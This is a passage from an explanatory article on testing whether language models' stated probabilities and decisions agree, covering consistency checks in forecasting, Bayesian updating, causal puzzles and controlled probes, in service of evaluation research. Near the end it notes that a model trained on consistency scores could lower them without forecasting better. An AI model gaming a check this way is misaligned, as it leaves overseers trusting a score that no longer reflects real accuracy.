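A smaller gap did not mean better decisions either. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap and also the lowest accuracy on the guideline questions, 15.8%. Gemini and GPT-5.5 acted too early on about 21% of those questions, either treating when they should have asked for information or treating before they had confirmed that the patient was eligible. The other seven models did so on 4.2% to 7.7%.

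Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped to ask for more evidence on 155 questions, while its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, did so on 4. A model that rarely stops has few chances to mention the right treatment and then hold back. The gap therefore partly measures a model's caution, and a developer could reduce it by making the model act more rashly.

### Choices that depend on costs

In the medical probe, the 8.3% is enough to answer part (d). If (d) asked whether to treat a person who tests positive, the answer would also depend on how bad it is to treat a healthy person compared with leaving a sick one untreated.

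Suppose that missing an illness is k times as bad as treating a healthy person. Treatment is the better choice if the chance of illness is above 1/(1 + k). With k = 4, the threshold is 20%. At an 8.3% chance of illness, treatment is better if k is above 11. A model that answers 8.3% and recommends treatment may have made a conclusion error, or it may have given a missed illness a very large weight.

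A tester who does not know what penalty a model attaches to each outcome can still check whether any fixed set of penalties would explain its choices. Yamin, Tang and colleagues developed tests of this kind in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (2026) and applied them to DeepSeek-R1, Llama-4 Scout and GPT-5 with either minimal or high reasoning. The four tasks were to diagnose heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. Each model gave the probability of the condition in one conversation. In another, it diagnosed the patient as having or not having the condition, or declined to decide.

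The first test checks whether a model's choice depends on information missing from its stated probability. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance of heart disease to two groups of patients, one with the disease and one without, but diagnoses it more often in the group that has it. Fixed costs cannot explain this, because they would lead to the same choices at the same probability. The model's choices must therefore depend on something about the patients that the 30% does not reflect.

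All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, some by much more than others. When the researchers used the stated probability to predict a model's choices, adding the patient's true condition reduced the prediction error by up to 23%, but in several cases by less than 1%.

Some of this may come from asking for the probability and the choice in separate conversations. When a model gave a probability for the same patient five times, its answers typically varied by about 10 percentage points. Even a model that always acted on its current estimate could therefore choose based on a slightly different estimate from the one it reported, and its choice could carry extra information about the patient.

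Yamin and colleagues then accounted for the patient's symptoms and test results, in case these affected the choice in some other way. The true condition still improved the predictions in 12 of the 16 combinations, which they interpret as a remaining inconsistency between beliefs and decisions. This step is less convincing because the language model sees only the symptoms and results, so the true condition cannot improve a prediction that already makes full use of them. The improvement more likely shows that the prediction method did not fully capture how the choices depended on the symptoms, which would be unsurprising with 200 cases per task.

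The second test is easier to interpret. However bad each kind of error is, a model should choose "yes" over "no" more often as its stated probability rises. Only Llama-4 Scout on the diabetes task significantly violated this, in half of the comparisons between lower and higher probabilities. GPT-5 with high reasoning had no violations on any task, including in comparisons that involved declining to decide. DeepSeek-R1 had several violations in comparisons that involved declining. On heart disease, for example, it violated the expected order between declining and "no" in 30% of comparisons.

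The researchers conclude that the models' probabilities and choices are not perfectly consistent, but that many of the deviations are mild. This seems fair for GPT-5. Its choices moved in the right direction as its probabilities changed, so a single diagnosis that looks wrong at a given probability is weak evidence of faulty reasoning.

### Separating errors from other goals

Whether a mismatch is an error depends on what the model was supposed to achieve. In the bandit test, Gemma was explicitly told to follow the UCB rule, so pressing a different button was a mistake. Without that instruction, the same press could be sensible. On the last of 50 steps, a player can no longer use new information, so one who wants the highest total should press the button that seems to give the highest reward, even if the UCB rule favours one the player has barely tried.

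In the paper's games with 20 buttons, the 9B and 27B models had lost less reward than the UCB rule after 50 steps. The researchers call this an artefact of the short games, since the rule spends at least 20 steps trying every button and has little time left to benefit. But if the goal were the best result in 50 steps, a model would have been right to ignore the rule.

In the oncology test, a model's request for more information is similarly hard to interpret. The model may be unable to choose a treatment, or it may judge that waiting is safer. To distinguish these cases, the tester can score the request as a separate kind of answer, then ask which treatment the model would choose if it had to decide now. Yamin and colleagues did this for their diagnoses.

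In the bandit task, a tester could ask Gemma which button has the highest value after it computes the values and before it chooses. If Gemma names an untried button and then presses green, it has failed to act on its own conclusion. If it names green, it had already misread its own list of values.

The tester can easily state the costs in the prompt and then vary them. In the medical probe, suppose a missed illness is 5 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. The treatment threshold is then 1/6, or 16.7%, so a person with an 8.3% chance of illness should go untreated. If a missed illness is 20 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/21, or 4.8%, and the same person should receive treatment. A model that calculates 8.3% and recommends treatment in both versions is not using the costs it was given. Caution doesn't justify treatment in the first version, because the stated costs already account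 for the harm of a missed illness.

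## Checking answers against each other without an answer key

Yamin and colleagues did not need to know which patients were ill to check whether a model diagnosed an illness more often when it gave that illness a higher probability. The same approach works for questions about the future, which have no answer key yet, because some combinations of answers cannot all be right.

Suppose a model gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and, in a separate conversation, a 40% chance of no rain. The two should sum to 100% but sum to 110%, so at least one is wrong whatever the weather does. Their errors must total at least 10 points, so at least one answer is off by 5 points or more. The check does not show which one, because the correct pair could be 70% and 30%, 60% and 40%, or something far from both answers.

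A second example uses the law of total probability, which says that an overall chance is the average of the chances in each possible situation, weighted by how likely each situation is. A model answers four questions about next Monday:

- How likely is a rail strike? 30%
- How likely is the train to be late if there is a strike? 80%
- How likely is it to be late if there is no strike? 20%
- How likely is it to be late? 55%

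The first three answers imply a 38% chance of a delay (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), which contradicts the fourth answer of 55%. Changing the 55% to 38% would remove the contradiction, but so would raising the chance of a strike to about 58%, or the chance of a delay without a strike to about 44%. Changing only the 80% would not be enough, because even a certain delay during a strike gives an overall chance of 44%. The 80% therefore cannot be the only wrong answer, but any one of the other three could be. The follow-through score, by contrast, tests only the conclusion, with the earlier answers taken as given.

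### Putting a price on a contradiction

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, introduced this approach for tasks where a model might be better than any human marker. They found that a chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions, and that an AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get better and then worse over time.

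Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the forecasting part to ten logical relations and measured each violation by the guaranteed profit a trader could make from it. If a forecaster would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 40 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't, a trader could sell the forecaster both tickets for $1.10 and pay out only $1 whether or not it rains.

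At fixed prices, the trader could repeat this forever, so Paleka and colleagues use a market in which each trade moves the price. A trader who moves a probability from an old value to a new one earns ln(new ÷ old) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − new) ÷ (1 − old)) if it does not. For the rain forecasts, the best trade moves 70% to 65.2% and 40% to 34.8%:

| | Trade on "rain" | Trade on "no rain" | Total |
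|---|---|---|---|
| It rains | −7.2 cents | +8.3 cents | +1.1 cents |
| It stays dry | +14.9 cents | −13.8 cents | +1.1 cents |

The violation score is this guaranteed profit. If a is the stated chance of an event and b the stated chance that it will not happen, the score is:

profit = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

Paleka and colleagues count a violation when a trader could make a profit of at least 1 cent from the answers, a threshold that allows for small random differences between replies. Answers of 50% that an event will happen and 60% that it won't would yield about 1 cent. Answers of 89% and 1% also add up to 10 points away from 100%, but they would yield 5.7 cents. The profit is larger because the first answer implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen, which is eleven times the chance given in the second answer.

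These checks need no answer key, but the questions must be linked correctly. GPT-4o wrote the related questions from basic ones. If it had paired "Will the bridge open by June?" with "Will the bridge still be closed in July?", a sensible forecaster could appear to contradict itself. A further call to a model therefore checked each group of questions and rejected faulty groups.

### Contradictions as a sign of poor forecasts

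Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built on eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked each question separately, and the questions were about events after the models' training data ended. The researchers already knew the outcomes, so they could compare each forecaster's contradictions with its Brier score. This score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

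The table shows how often the reasoning model o1-mini violated each relation on questions from forecasting websites. The last two columns show how strongly the forecasters' trading losses correlated with their Brier scores, first on those questions and then on questions written from news articles.

| Relation | What must hold | o1-mini violations | Websites | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
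| Paraphrase | Two wordings get the same probability | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And with or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | P(A or B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 60% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
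| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conditional chain | The same rule for three events | 30% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Total probability | The rule from the rail strike example | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten together | | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The violation rates are weak evidence of which relation is hardest. A forecaster that answered at random would almost never satisfy "negation" but would satisfy "consequence" about half the time, because "consequence" only requires one number to be no larger than another.

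The two conditional checks predicted accuracy best on both sets of questions. Several other correlations nearly vanished or changed sign between the two sets. Paleka and colleagues note that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate. They also correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. The correlation was 0.55 for the website questions and 0.38 for the news questions, and the ten checks together did only slightly better. Their advantage was larger, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.66, under a second measure of violation, which compares the answers with those of a forecaster that counts outcomes in random simulations.

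All these correlations come from a small set of forecasters, and the researchers left out any that did worse than always answering 50%. They also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, so others can compare forecasters before anyone knows the outcomes.

### Contradictions in newer models

Models from 2026 pass some of the simpler checks. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports that, across 50 English items, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone. All three broke the expected order between dose and response in about 29% to 33% of cases, but that order holds only where the effect rises with the dose and is not a law of probability.

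Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested the law of total probability on seven current models. In one item, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year, and the model has to judge from their track records how much to trust them. Separate prompts ask for the chance of closure, the chance that a newspaper called the Vigoum Gazette is careful, and the chance of closure in each case. The correct answers show how the figures fit together:

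0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

The Gazette has a 25.8% chance of being careful. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is not, so the overall chance of the plant closing is 30.7%.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent of the seven models. Their direct answers differed from the figures calculated from their other answers by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Their average gaps were 0.08 and 0.12 on a scale where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%, compared with 0.26 for both Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 and 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. All seven models were almost perfectly coherent on purely synthetic items that stated every number. The large gaps came mostly from verbal descriptions such as "usually" and claims with several parts.

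Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to tell unstable answers from lasting contradictions. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several replies would shrink them. Gemini's gaps tended to persist on the same items, so asking again would not remove them.

Because these items had correct answers, Potash could also check which of two conflicting answers was closer to the truth. Among items with a large gap, Gemini's rebuilt figure was closer than its direct answer 64% of the time, but Haiku's was closer only 28% of the time. Always using the rebuilt figure would therefore improve Gemini's answers and worsen Haiku's. A large gap was still a useful warning, because in every model, direct answers with a large gap were on average at least twice as far from the truth as those with a small one. Part of this difference is guaranteed, since the gap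 between two estimates cannot be larger than the sum of their errors.

### A whole population and its subgroups

The law of total probability also applies to shares of a population. Suppose that 30% of a country's adults live in cities, and a model estimates that 50% of city dwellers and 10% of everyone else take a bus every week. These figures imply that 22% of all adults do. If the model answers 35% when asked directly, its answers conflict.

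Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026), in *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, ran this test on frontier models in several subject areas. They split a population in two, split each half again, and so on. At each level, they described the subgroups to the model and combined its estimates, weighted by subgroup size. The totals should be the same at every level, but inconsistencies were widespread.

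For part of the study, Wolf and colleagues prompted the model to answer as a member of each subgroup and compared the results with data from real people. Totals rebuilt from small subgroups were often closer to the human data than the model's direct estimates for the whole population. They call this pattern the macro fallacy and suggest that the models contain relevant information about the subgroups but do not reliably use it to estimate the whole population. In the bus example, the model would correctly estimate that few people outside cities take the bus, yet give an overall figure that fits city dwellers better.

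Averaging could also explain some of the improvement, since adding up many replies evens out random errors that would affect a single direct answer. A tester could separate the two explanations by asking the direct question as many times as there are subgroups and averaging the replies.

A better total can also come from poor subgroup estimates. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models' answers for individual groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. This is compatible with Wolf and colleagues' result because subgroup errors can cancel. If a model's estimate is 15 points too high for one half of a population and 15 points too low for the other, the total is exactly right. Ratto's baseline, the survey's true average, is also harder to beat than a model's own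 direct estimate.

### Changing a belief after new evidence

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured whether models' own probabilities follow Bayes' rule when new evidence arrives. In one case, a model reads a remark about literature and completes the sentence "My favourite author is" with William Shakespeare or Jane Austen. The evidence is a statement that the speaker prefers reading social observers. The researchers take three quantities from separate runs:

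1. The odds of Austen against Shakespeare before the evidence.
2. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the model finds the evidence after "Jane Austen" than after "William Shakespeare".
3. The odds after the evidence.

The third should equal the first multiplied by the second. With made-up numbers, odds of 1 to 2 and a likelihood ratio of 6 should become 3 to 1. If the model's new odds are only 2 to 1, it has multiplied the old ones by 4. On a logarithmic scale, the expected update is ln 6, or 1.79, and the observed update is ln 4, or 1.39. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, or BCC, is the correlation between the two over 6,460 such cases:

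BCC = correlation(log likelihood ratio, log odds after − log odds before)

The BCC rose with model size. It was 0.48 for a GPT-2 model with 0.14 billion parameters and 0.74 for a Qwen2.5 model with 14.8 billion. Across all the models, its correlation with the logarithm of the number of parameters was 0.906.

But a correlation ignores the overall size of the updates. A model that always updated exactly half as much as it should would have a perfect BCC of 1, although nearly all its answers would violate Bayes' rule. Imran and colleagues therefore also report the slope of observed against expected updates, which should be 1. It was below 1 for every model, and only 0.48 for the larger Qwen2.5 model. The trend shows that larger models distinguish better between strong and weak evidence, but not that their probabilities are consistent with each other.

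The study covers only base models, which are trained only to continue text, with fewer than 15 billion parameters. It also treats the probability a model gives a phrase as a belief, which the researchers say may not match the beliefs the model acts on. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) has since applied the BCC to beliefs that models state during games and to beliefs estimated from their internal processing.

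### Four types of reasoner

When correct answers are available, a tester can measure truth and coherence separately. Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models*, call reasoning externally valid if the answers match the truth and internally consistent if answers that should be equal match each other. This gives four types of reasoning: valid and consistent, valid but inconsistent, invalid but consistent, and invalid and inconsistent.

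Suppose a journey has two legs that cost 1.5 and 2.0. A tester asks for the total cost in one question and the sum of the two legs' costs in another, and accepts answers that differ by up to 10%.

| Type | Total cost | Sum of the legs |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and consistent | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Valid but inconsistent | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Invalid but consistent | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Invalid and inconsistent | 3.5 | 5.0 |

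The second type exists only because of the tolerance. Both 3.2 and 3.8 are within 10% of 3.5, but they differ from each other by more than that. The second type is impossible with yes-or-no answers. Maasch and colleagues use the rule that a number divisible by both 2 and 3 is divisible by 6. A reasoner asked whether 12 is divisible by both 2 and 3, and whether it is divisible by 6, can answer yes twice, no twice, or one of each. If it gives one of each, it contradicts itself, and one of its answers must be false.

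The third type has a consistent bias. A model that doubles every cost still gives the two questions the same answer, as it should, and halving its figures would correct both. No single correction would fix the fourth type's answers.

The experiment used a puzzle about a party. Xinyu is happy if she gets at least 7 candies, Ara is happy if Xinyu is happy or if he gets at least 7, and similar rules lead through several guests to Yasmin. Maasch and colleagues wanted the probability that Yasmin is happy if Xinyu is and unhappy if Xinyu is not. All of Xinyu's influence passes through Celine and then Daphne, so this probability is the product of three shorter ones:

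P(Xinyu → Yasmin) = P(Xinyu → Celine) × P(Celine → Daphne) × P(Daphne → Yasmin)

If the three were 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, for example, the whole would have to be 0.2.

The researchers estimated these probabilities from the models' answers to many yes-or-no questions about who would be happy, some of which fixed a guest's happiness in advance. They calculated 1,000 estimates of each probability. Reasoning passed if at least 90% of the estimates were within 10% of the correct value.

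Only OpenAI's o1 was valid and consistent. GPT-4o came close to "valid but inconsistent" when the prompt included two worked examples. Without them, it was invalid and inconsistent, as were Phi-3-Mini and all the Llama models. No model was invalid but consistent.

The label for GPT-4o is generous. With the worked examples, an average of more than 95% of its estimates for the products were valid, but none of its direct estimates of Xinyu's effect on Yasmin were, so its reasoning was not valid throughout. This looks more like the compositionality gap, where a model gets most of the parts right but the whole wrong. In some replies, GPT-4o followed the chain of guests part of the way and then ignored the rest. The results come from a single puzzle and from models released in 2024 or earlier, and the researchers offer them as a demonstration of the method.

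### Coherent answers from a model that knows nothing

A model can pass many coherence checks by answering 50% to everything. It satisfies seven of the ten relations that Paleka and colleagues tested, including negation, paraphrase and total probability. It fails the other three:

- But: "A or B" should be 50% + 50% = 100%, and the model answers 50%.
- Conditional: "A and B" should be 50% × 50% = 25%.
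- Conditional chain: "A and B and C" should be 12.5%.

The two conditional checks were also the best predictors of accuracy, possibly because a forecaster cannot pass them by hedging. In the test by Potash, a model that hedges by answering 50% to every question would pass whenever there are two possibilities, such as a careful or a careless newspaper. It would fail with three possible faults in a machine, because its probabilities would sum to 150%.

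A slightly better imitation passes all ten checks. It treats every basic question as an independent coin toss and does the arithmetic correctly, so it answers 50% for A, 25% for "A and B" and 75% for "A or B". Its Brier score on the basic questions is still 0.25, the same as that of the model that always answers 50%. More checks of this kind would not expose it, because its answers are logically consistent with a world in which the events really are independent coin tosses.

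Paleka and colleagues also tried correcting a real model's forecasts. Their forecaster asks GPT-4o-mini a question and some related ones, finds the trade that exploits any contradiction, and returns the corrected probability for the original question. In the rain example, it would return 65.2% instead of 70%. The guaranteed profit means that the corrected pair of forecasts is better overall whatever happens, at least under the market's logarithmic scoring. But if it rains, 65.2% is a worse answer than 70% to the user's question. In their tests, the forecaster became more consistent on the relations used to correct it, but it didn't reliably improve on other relations or in accuracy.

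The same problem could arise in training. Pres, Li and colleagues argue in *Position* that developers should optimise models for self-consistency, because many failures are hard to detect without comparing answers to different inputs. But Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on their violation scores could learn to lower them without forecasting any better. They suggest using randomly selected checks for each question, or a second model that looks for checks the first is likely to fail.

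## Rival explanations and the controls that rule them out

An apparent conclusion error may come from a misread question, a preference for one answer letter, or a shortcut that happened to give the right earlier answers, rather than from faulty reasoning. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, Nik Khah (2026) built an experiment that separates many of these explanations. The study was small, using $13.19 of rented computing, but it has more controls than most larger ones.

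### A game with a scorekeeper who may lie

In each round of the game, a player chooses between two options, one worth a point and the other worth nothing, and a scorekeeper reports the result. The reports are accurate for four rounds. After that, the options may have swapped values, the scorekeeper may have started reporting the opposite of every result, or both or neither may have happened. The language model reads the history of a game and answers a question about it.

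| Round | Choice | Reported points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | M | 1 |
| 2 | W | 0 |
| 3 | M | 1 |
| 4 | W | 0 |
| 5 | M | 0 |
| 6 | W | 1 |
| 7 | C | 1 |
| 8 | D | 0 |

The reports on M and W reverse in round 5. Either the options swapped values and the scorekeeper is honestly reporting 0 for M, or M is still worth a point and the scorekeeper is lying. More rounds would not show which is true, because both explanations predict the same reports in every later round. Nik Khah takes this problem from Everitt and colleagues, who proved in 2017 that no learning strategy can beat guessing here without some assumption about how the reports can go wrong.

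One extra line in the prompt settles the question. This verified record gives the true result of one round next to the scorekeeper's report. Here, it says that round 5 really paid 0 points and that the scorekeeper reported 0. The model can then reason in three steps:

1. The report on round 5 was true.
2. A scorekeeper who starts lying keeps lying, so this one is honest.
3. The reports reversed although the scorekeeper is honest, so the options swapped values.

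If the record had said that round 5 paid 1 point, the scorekeeper would be lying and the values would be unchanged.

Rounds 7 and 8 introduce two new options, C and D. For each history, the model answers two questions in separate prompts: whether the scorekeeper has been accurate since round 5, and which new option pays. C pays if the scorekeeper is honest, and D pays otherwise. The record covers only M or W, so it doesn't contain the second answer, and the model has to work out whether the scorekeeper is honest.

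### Matched histories

The two hidden changes combine into four situations. The table shows how well a simple shortcut, the flip rule, works in each. Under this rule, the scorekeeper counts as lying if the reports reversed and as honest if they did not.

| Scorekeeper | Option values | Do the reports reverse? | Flip rule's verdict | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Unchanged | No | Honest | Yes |
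| Honest | Swapped | Yes | Lying | No |
| Lying | Unchanged | Yes | Lying | Yes |
| Lying | Swapped | No | Honest | No |

The flip rule is right in two of the four situations, so it scores 50%. If the values never swapped, only the first and third rows would remain, and the rule would score 100%.

The situations in the first and fourth rows form one matched pair, and those in the second and third rows form another. Within each pair, the history given to the model is identical and only the record differs. Any rule that ignores the record therefore gives both situations the same verdict and gets one of them wrong. This rules out the explanation that some other clue in the history revealed the answer.

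Nik Khah tested three large models on 64 games, each in all four situations. These are the shares of correct verdicts on the scorekeeper:

| Situation | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, values unchanged | 84.4% | 61.7% | 74.2% |
| Honest, values swapped | 75.8% | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| Lying, values unchanged | 93.4% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Lying, values swapped | 93.8% | 100% | 99.6% |

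Qwen 72B identified a liar every time, but it also called an honest scorekeeper a liar in 38% of cases where nothing had changed. Resampling whole games gives a range of 29% to 48% for this false-alarm rate.

Qwen 72B's 100% on the lying cases would be misleading without the honest games, because a model that always answers "lying" would get the same score. The average over all four situations, 75.9%, is not much better as a summary. A joint score, which counts a matched pair only when both answers are right, gives zero to both the flip rule and the always-"lying" model. Since Qwen 72B got every lying case right, its joint score equals its accuracy on the honest games, which averages about 52%.

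### Removing the record and printing the answer

A model might ignore the record and give the same verdict it would give without it. Nik Khah measured that default by asking the same question with the record removed. The table shows how often Qwen 72B answered "lying" in that test, alongside the results above.

| History | No record | Record agrees with the report | Record contradicts the report |
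|---|---|---|---|
| Reports did not reverse | 19% | 38% | 100% |
| Reports reversed | 100% | 58% | 100% |

Qwen 72B largely followed the flip rule without the record, but its verdicts matched the rule only 55% of the time when it had the record, so it was clearly using the record, though not always correctly. When the reports had not reversed, a record confirming that the scorekeeper had told the truth raised its accusation rate from 19% to 38%. Llama's rate also rose, from 16% to 26%, while Qwen 32B's fell from 36% to 16%.

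The next control tests whether the model can understand the question and pick the matching letter. Nik Khah printed the answer in the prompt by stating whether the values had swapped and whether the scorekeeper had begun to lie. Qwen 72B then answered correctly every time when nothing had changed, so misunderstanding the question or the answer format does not explain its 38% error rate with the record. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, got only 62% right across all situations even with the answer printed, so its other results are not evidence about its reasoning.

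Printing the answer does not test whether a model can compare the record with the report, so a tester could add a part that asks whether the two agree. If a model said they agree and then called the scorekeeper a liar, that would be much clearer evidence of a conclusion error.

Nik Khah also gave the models the printed answer and the record together. When nothing had changed and the scorekeeper was honest, Llama's accuracy fell from 96% to 71%, even though the record agreed with both the scorekeeper and the printed answer. The added text included a rule explaining what a verified record is, and any mention of checking may make a model suspicious. A record of round 3 would test this, because it would look the same but contain no information about the rounds in doubt.

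### Answer letters, rounds and wordings

The model replies with one of two letters, such as K for "accurately" or Q for "the opposite". The letters vary between games, and the letter for "accurately" is the earlier one in half of them, so a model that always picks the earlier letter scores 50%.

In the first set of games, however, "honest" was the later letter whenever the record was about round 6. With the values unchanged, Qwen 72B cleared 84% of honest scorekeepers when the record was about round 5 and 40% when it was about round 6, but either the round or the letter could have caused the difference. Nik Khah noticed this before writing up the results and ran a second set with the letters reversed, so that the two sets together separate the effects. The table gives the differences in accuracy on honest scorekeepers, in percentage points, first with the values unchanged and then with them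 swapped.

| Model | Record on round 5 rather than 6 | "Honest" is the earlier letter rather than the later |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B | +24, +28 | −2, −1 |
| Qwen 72B | +35, +33 | +9, +13 |
| Llama 70B | +18, +12 | +22, +32 |

The round mattered most for the Qwen models and the letter mattered most for Llama, although neither feature contains information about the scorekeeper's honesty. Qwen 72B's letter effects and the smaller of Llama's two round effects could be due to chance. For lying scorekeepers, neither feature changed any model's accuracy by more than 3.5 points.

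Balancing the letters keeps a preference for one letter from distorting the average, but the preference still affects individual answers. If Llama gets a verdict wrong, it might have answered correctly with the letters swapped. A tester who wants to interpret the pattern of answers on a single probe therefore needs to run that probe with both letter arrangements.

Each history also appears in four wordings, to check whether the result depends on the phrasing. When nothing had changed, Qwen 72B cleared 81% of honest scorekeepers when the history was written as sports commentary, but only 38% when it was written as meeting minutes. It caught every liar in all four wordings. Qwen 32B's bias reversed in narrated prose, where it cleared every honest scorekeeper and missed about a quarter of the liars. A test using only narrated prose would have led to the opposite conclusion about that model's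 bias.

### Rules fixed in advance

A researcher who sees the results first can choose the interpretation that suits them. Nik Khah wrote down the rules and some predictions beforehand, and one prediction was clearly wrong. He expected Qwen 72B to accuse 35% of honest scorekeepers when the values had swapped, but it accused 58%.

One rule required a model to score at least 90% when the answer was printed. All three large models met that threshold on average across situations. But in the situation where the values had swapped and the scorekeeper was honest, Qwen 72B scored 88.7% and Llama 74.2%. The rule did not specify whether the threshold applied to the average or to each situation, and Nik Khah says he first chose the reading that favored his result.

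Another rule was that a model should not score higher with the record alone than with the record and the printed answer together. Llama broke this rule for honest scorekeepers when nothing had changed, scoring 74.2% with the record alone and 70.7% with both. If both rules apply to each situation separately, neither of Llama's results for honest scorekeepers counts, and neither does Qwen 72B's 58%. Qwen 72B's 38% does count, because the model scored 100% in that situation when the answer was printed.

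### A correct verdict followed by the wrong option

Each history has two questions, so Nik Khah could also pair the answers. He took the games in which a model had correctly called the scorekeeper a liar and checked which new option it chose in the separate prompt. These are conditional conclusion accuracies:

| Model | Values unchanged | Values swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B | 11.7% | 20.0% |
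| Qwen 72B | 14.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 70B | 36.9% | 43.9% |

The paper also reports how often each model chose the option the scorekeeper had named as the winner, which allows a check on Qwen 72B's row. When the scorekeeper lies, that option is always wrong. Qwen 72B identified every liar, so no games are excluded from its row and the two figures must add up to 100%. They do, with 14.5% and 85.5% when the values were unchanged and 18.0% and 82.0% when they had swapped.

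The Qwen models were not guessing, because guessing would score 50% and they scored lower. They usually chose the answer that matched the scorekeeper's report, even though they had labelled that scorekeeper a liar in the other prompt. When the prompt stated outright that the scorekeeper was lying, they scored 98.7% to 99.4% on the same question, so they could choose the right option when given that information.

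For Qwen 72B, the 18.0% is stronger evidence than the 14.5%. When the values were unchanged, the reports reversed, and the model would have said "lying" even without the record. When the values had swapped, the reports did not reverse, so the model's correct verdicts depended much more on the record.

Nik Khah compares the result to the knowing-doing gap that Schmied and colleagues found in their button game. But Gemma had already written the values in its reply when it chose a button, whereas the models here chose an option without their verdict in the prompt. They may have chosen without assessing whether the scorekeeper was honest. A tester could check this by adding the model's own verdict to the second prompt, like the reminders in the theory-of-mind studies.

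The models also could not write out their reasoning before answering. Nik Khah compared the probabilities of the two answer letters as the next word and counted the more probable one as the answer. Models that can write out the steps might do much better. The results show how three models from 2024 answer in a single step, and current models might not make the same mistakes.

### Ambiguous links

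A probe requires that only one conclusion follow from the earlier answers, a condition the scorekeeper game may not fully meet. According to the prompt, the changes may have happened "after round 4", and a scorekeeper who starts lying keeps lying. So one false report proves that all later reports are false, but after a true report in round 5, the lying could still have started in round 6.

The question offers only two answers, that the scorekeeper has been accurate since round 5 or has reported the opposite since round 5, which suggests that nothing changed later. Still, a model that considers a later change has a reason to doubt an honest scorekeeper but no reason to doubt that a liar is lying, which is the pattern Nik Khah found. This ambiguity cannot explain everything, because a true report in round 6 should give a model more reason to trust the scorekeeper than one in round 5, yet all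 three models did worse with it. A tester could settle the matter by adding to the question that any change took effect in round 5.

*Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) gives another example, from a test about Scrum, a method for organising teamwork. One question is about where a team registers its most impactful improvements. The answer key follows a general rule in the official guide, but the models followed a more specific rule about improvements. The question does not specify which rule applies, so the models may have reasoned correctly from the specific rule.

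A tester can find such links by giving several people the correct answers to the earlier parts and asking each for the conclusion. If they disagree, the probe needs rewriting. Annotators for *LakeQA* (2026) did a similar check on multi-step questions, confirming that each answer was needed for the next question and that the evidence allowed only one final answer.

Models can help find ambiguous questions. *MARCH* (2025), a collection of deliberately ambiguous multi-step questions, includes a question only if four detectors all agree on its type of ambiguity. A tester who wants to remove ambiguous questions should instead review any question that even one detector flags.

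### Wrong answer keys

Small error rates in the answer key add up when a score requires every part to be correct. Suppose each probe has six parts, and the key is wrong for 5% of probes on each part. If the errors are independent, the key is right on all six parts for 0.95⁶ of the probes, so a perfect model can get a joint score of at most about 73.5%. The limit would be 70% if no probe had more than one error in its key, and 95% if all the errors fell on the same probes.

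Wrong answer keys can also make a model seem to draw wrong conclusions. If 5% of the conclusion keys are wrong and the other keys are right, a perfect model appears to draw the wrong conclusion on 5% of its probes. That is more than the 3.5% of replies in which Chu and colleagues found a model departing from its own sound reasoning.

The best way to check the answer key for errors is to work out the answers again by a separate method. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes this for MedCalc, a test of medical calculations. Some of the original answers used values extracted wrongly from the patient's notes, and others combined the values wrongly. Physicians reviewed seven of the suspected errors and agreed that all seven were errors. In a probe, a wrongly extracted value affects the key for an earlier part and any conclusion calculated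 from it, while a mistake in combining values affects only the conclusion.

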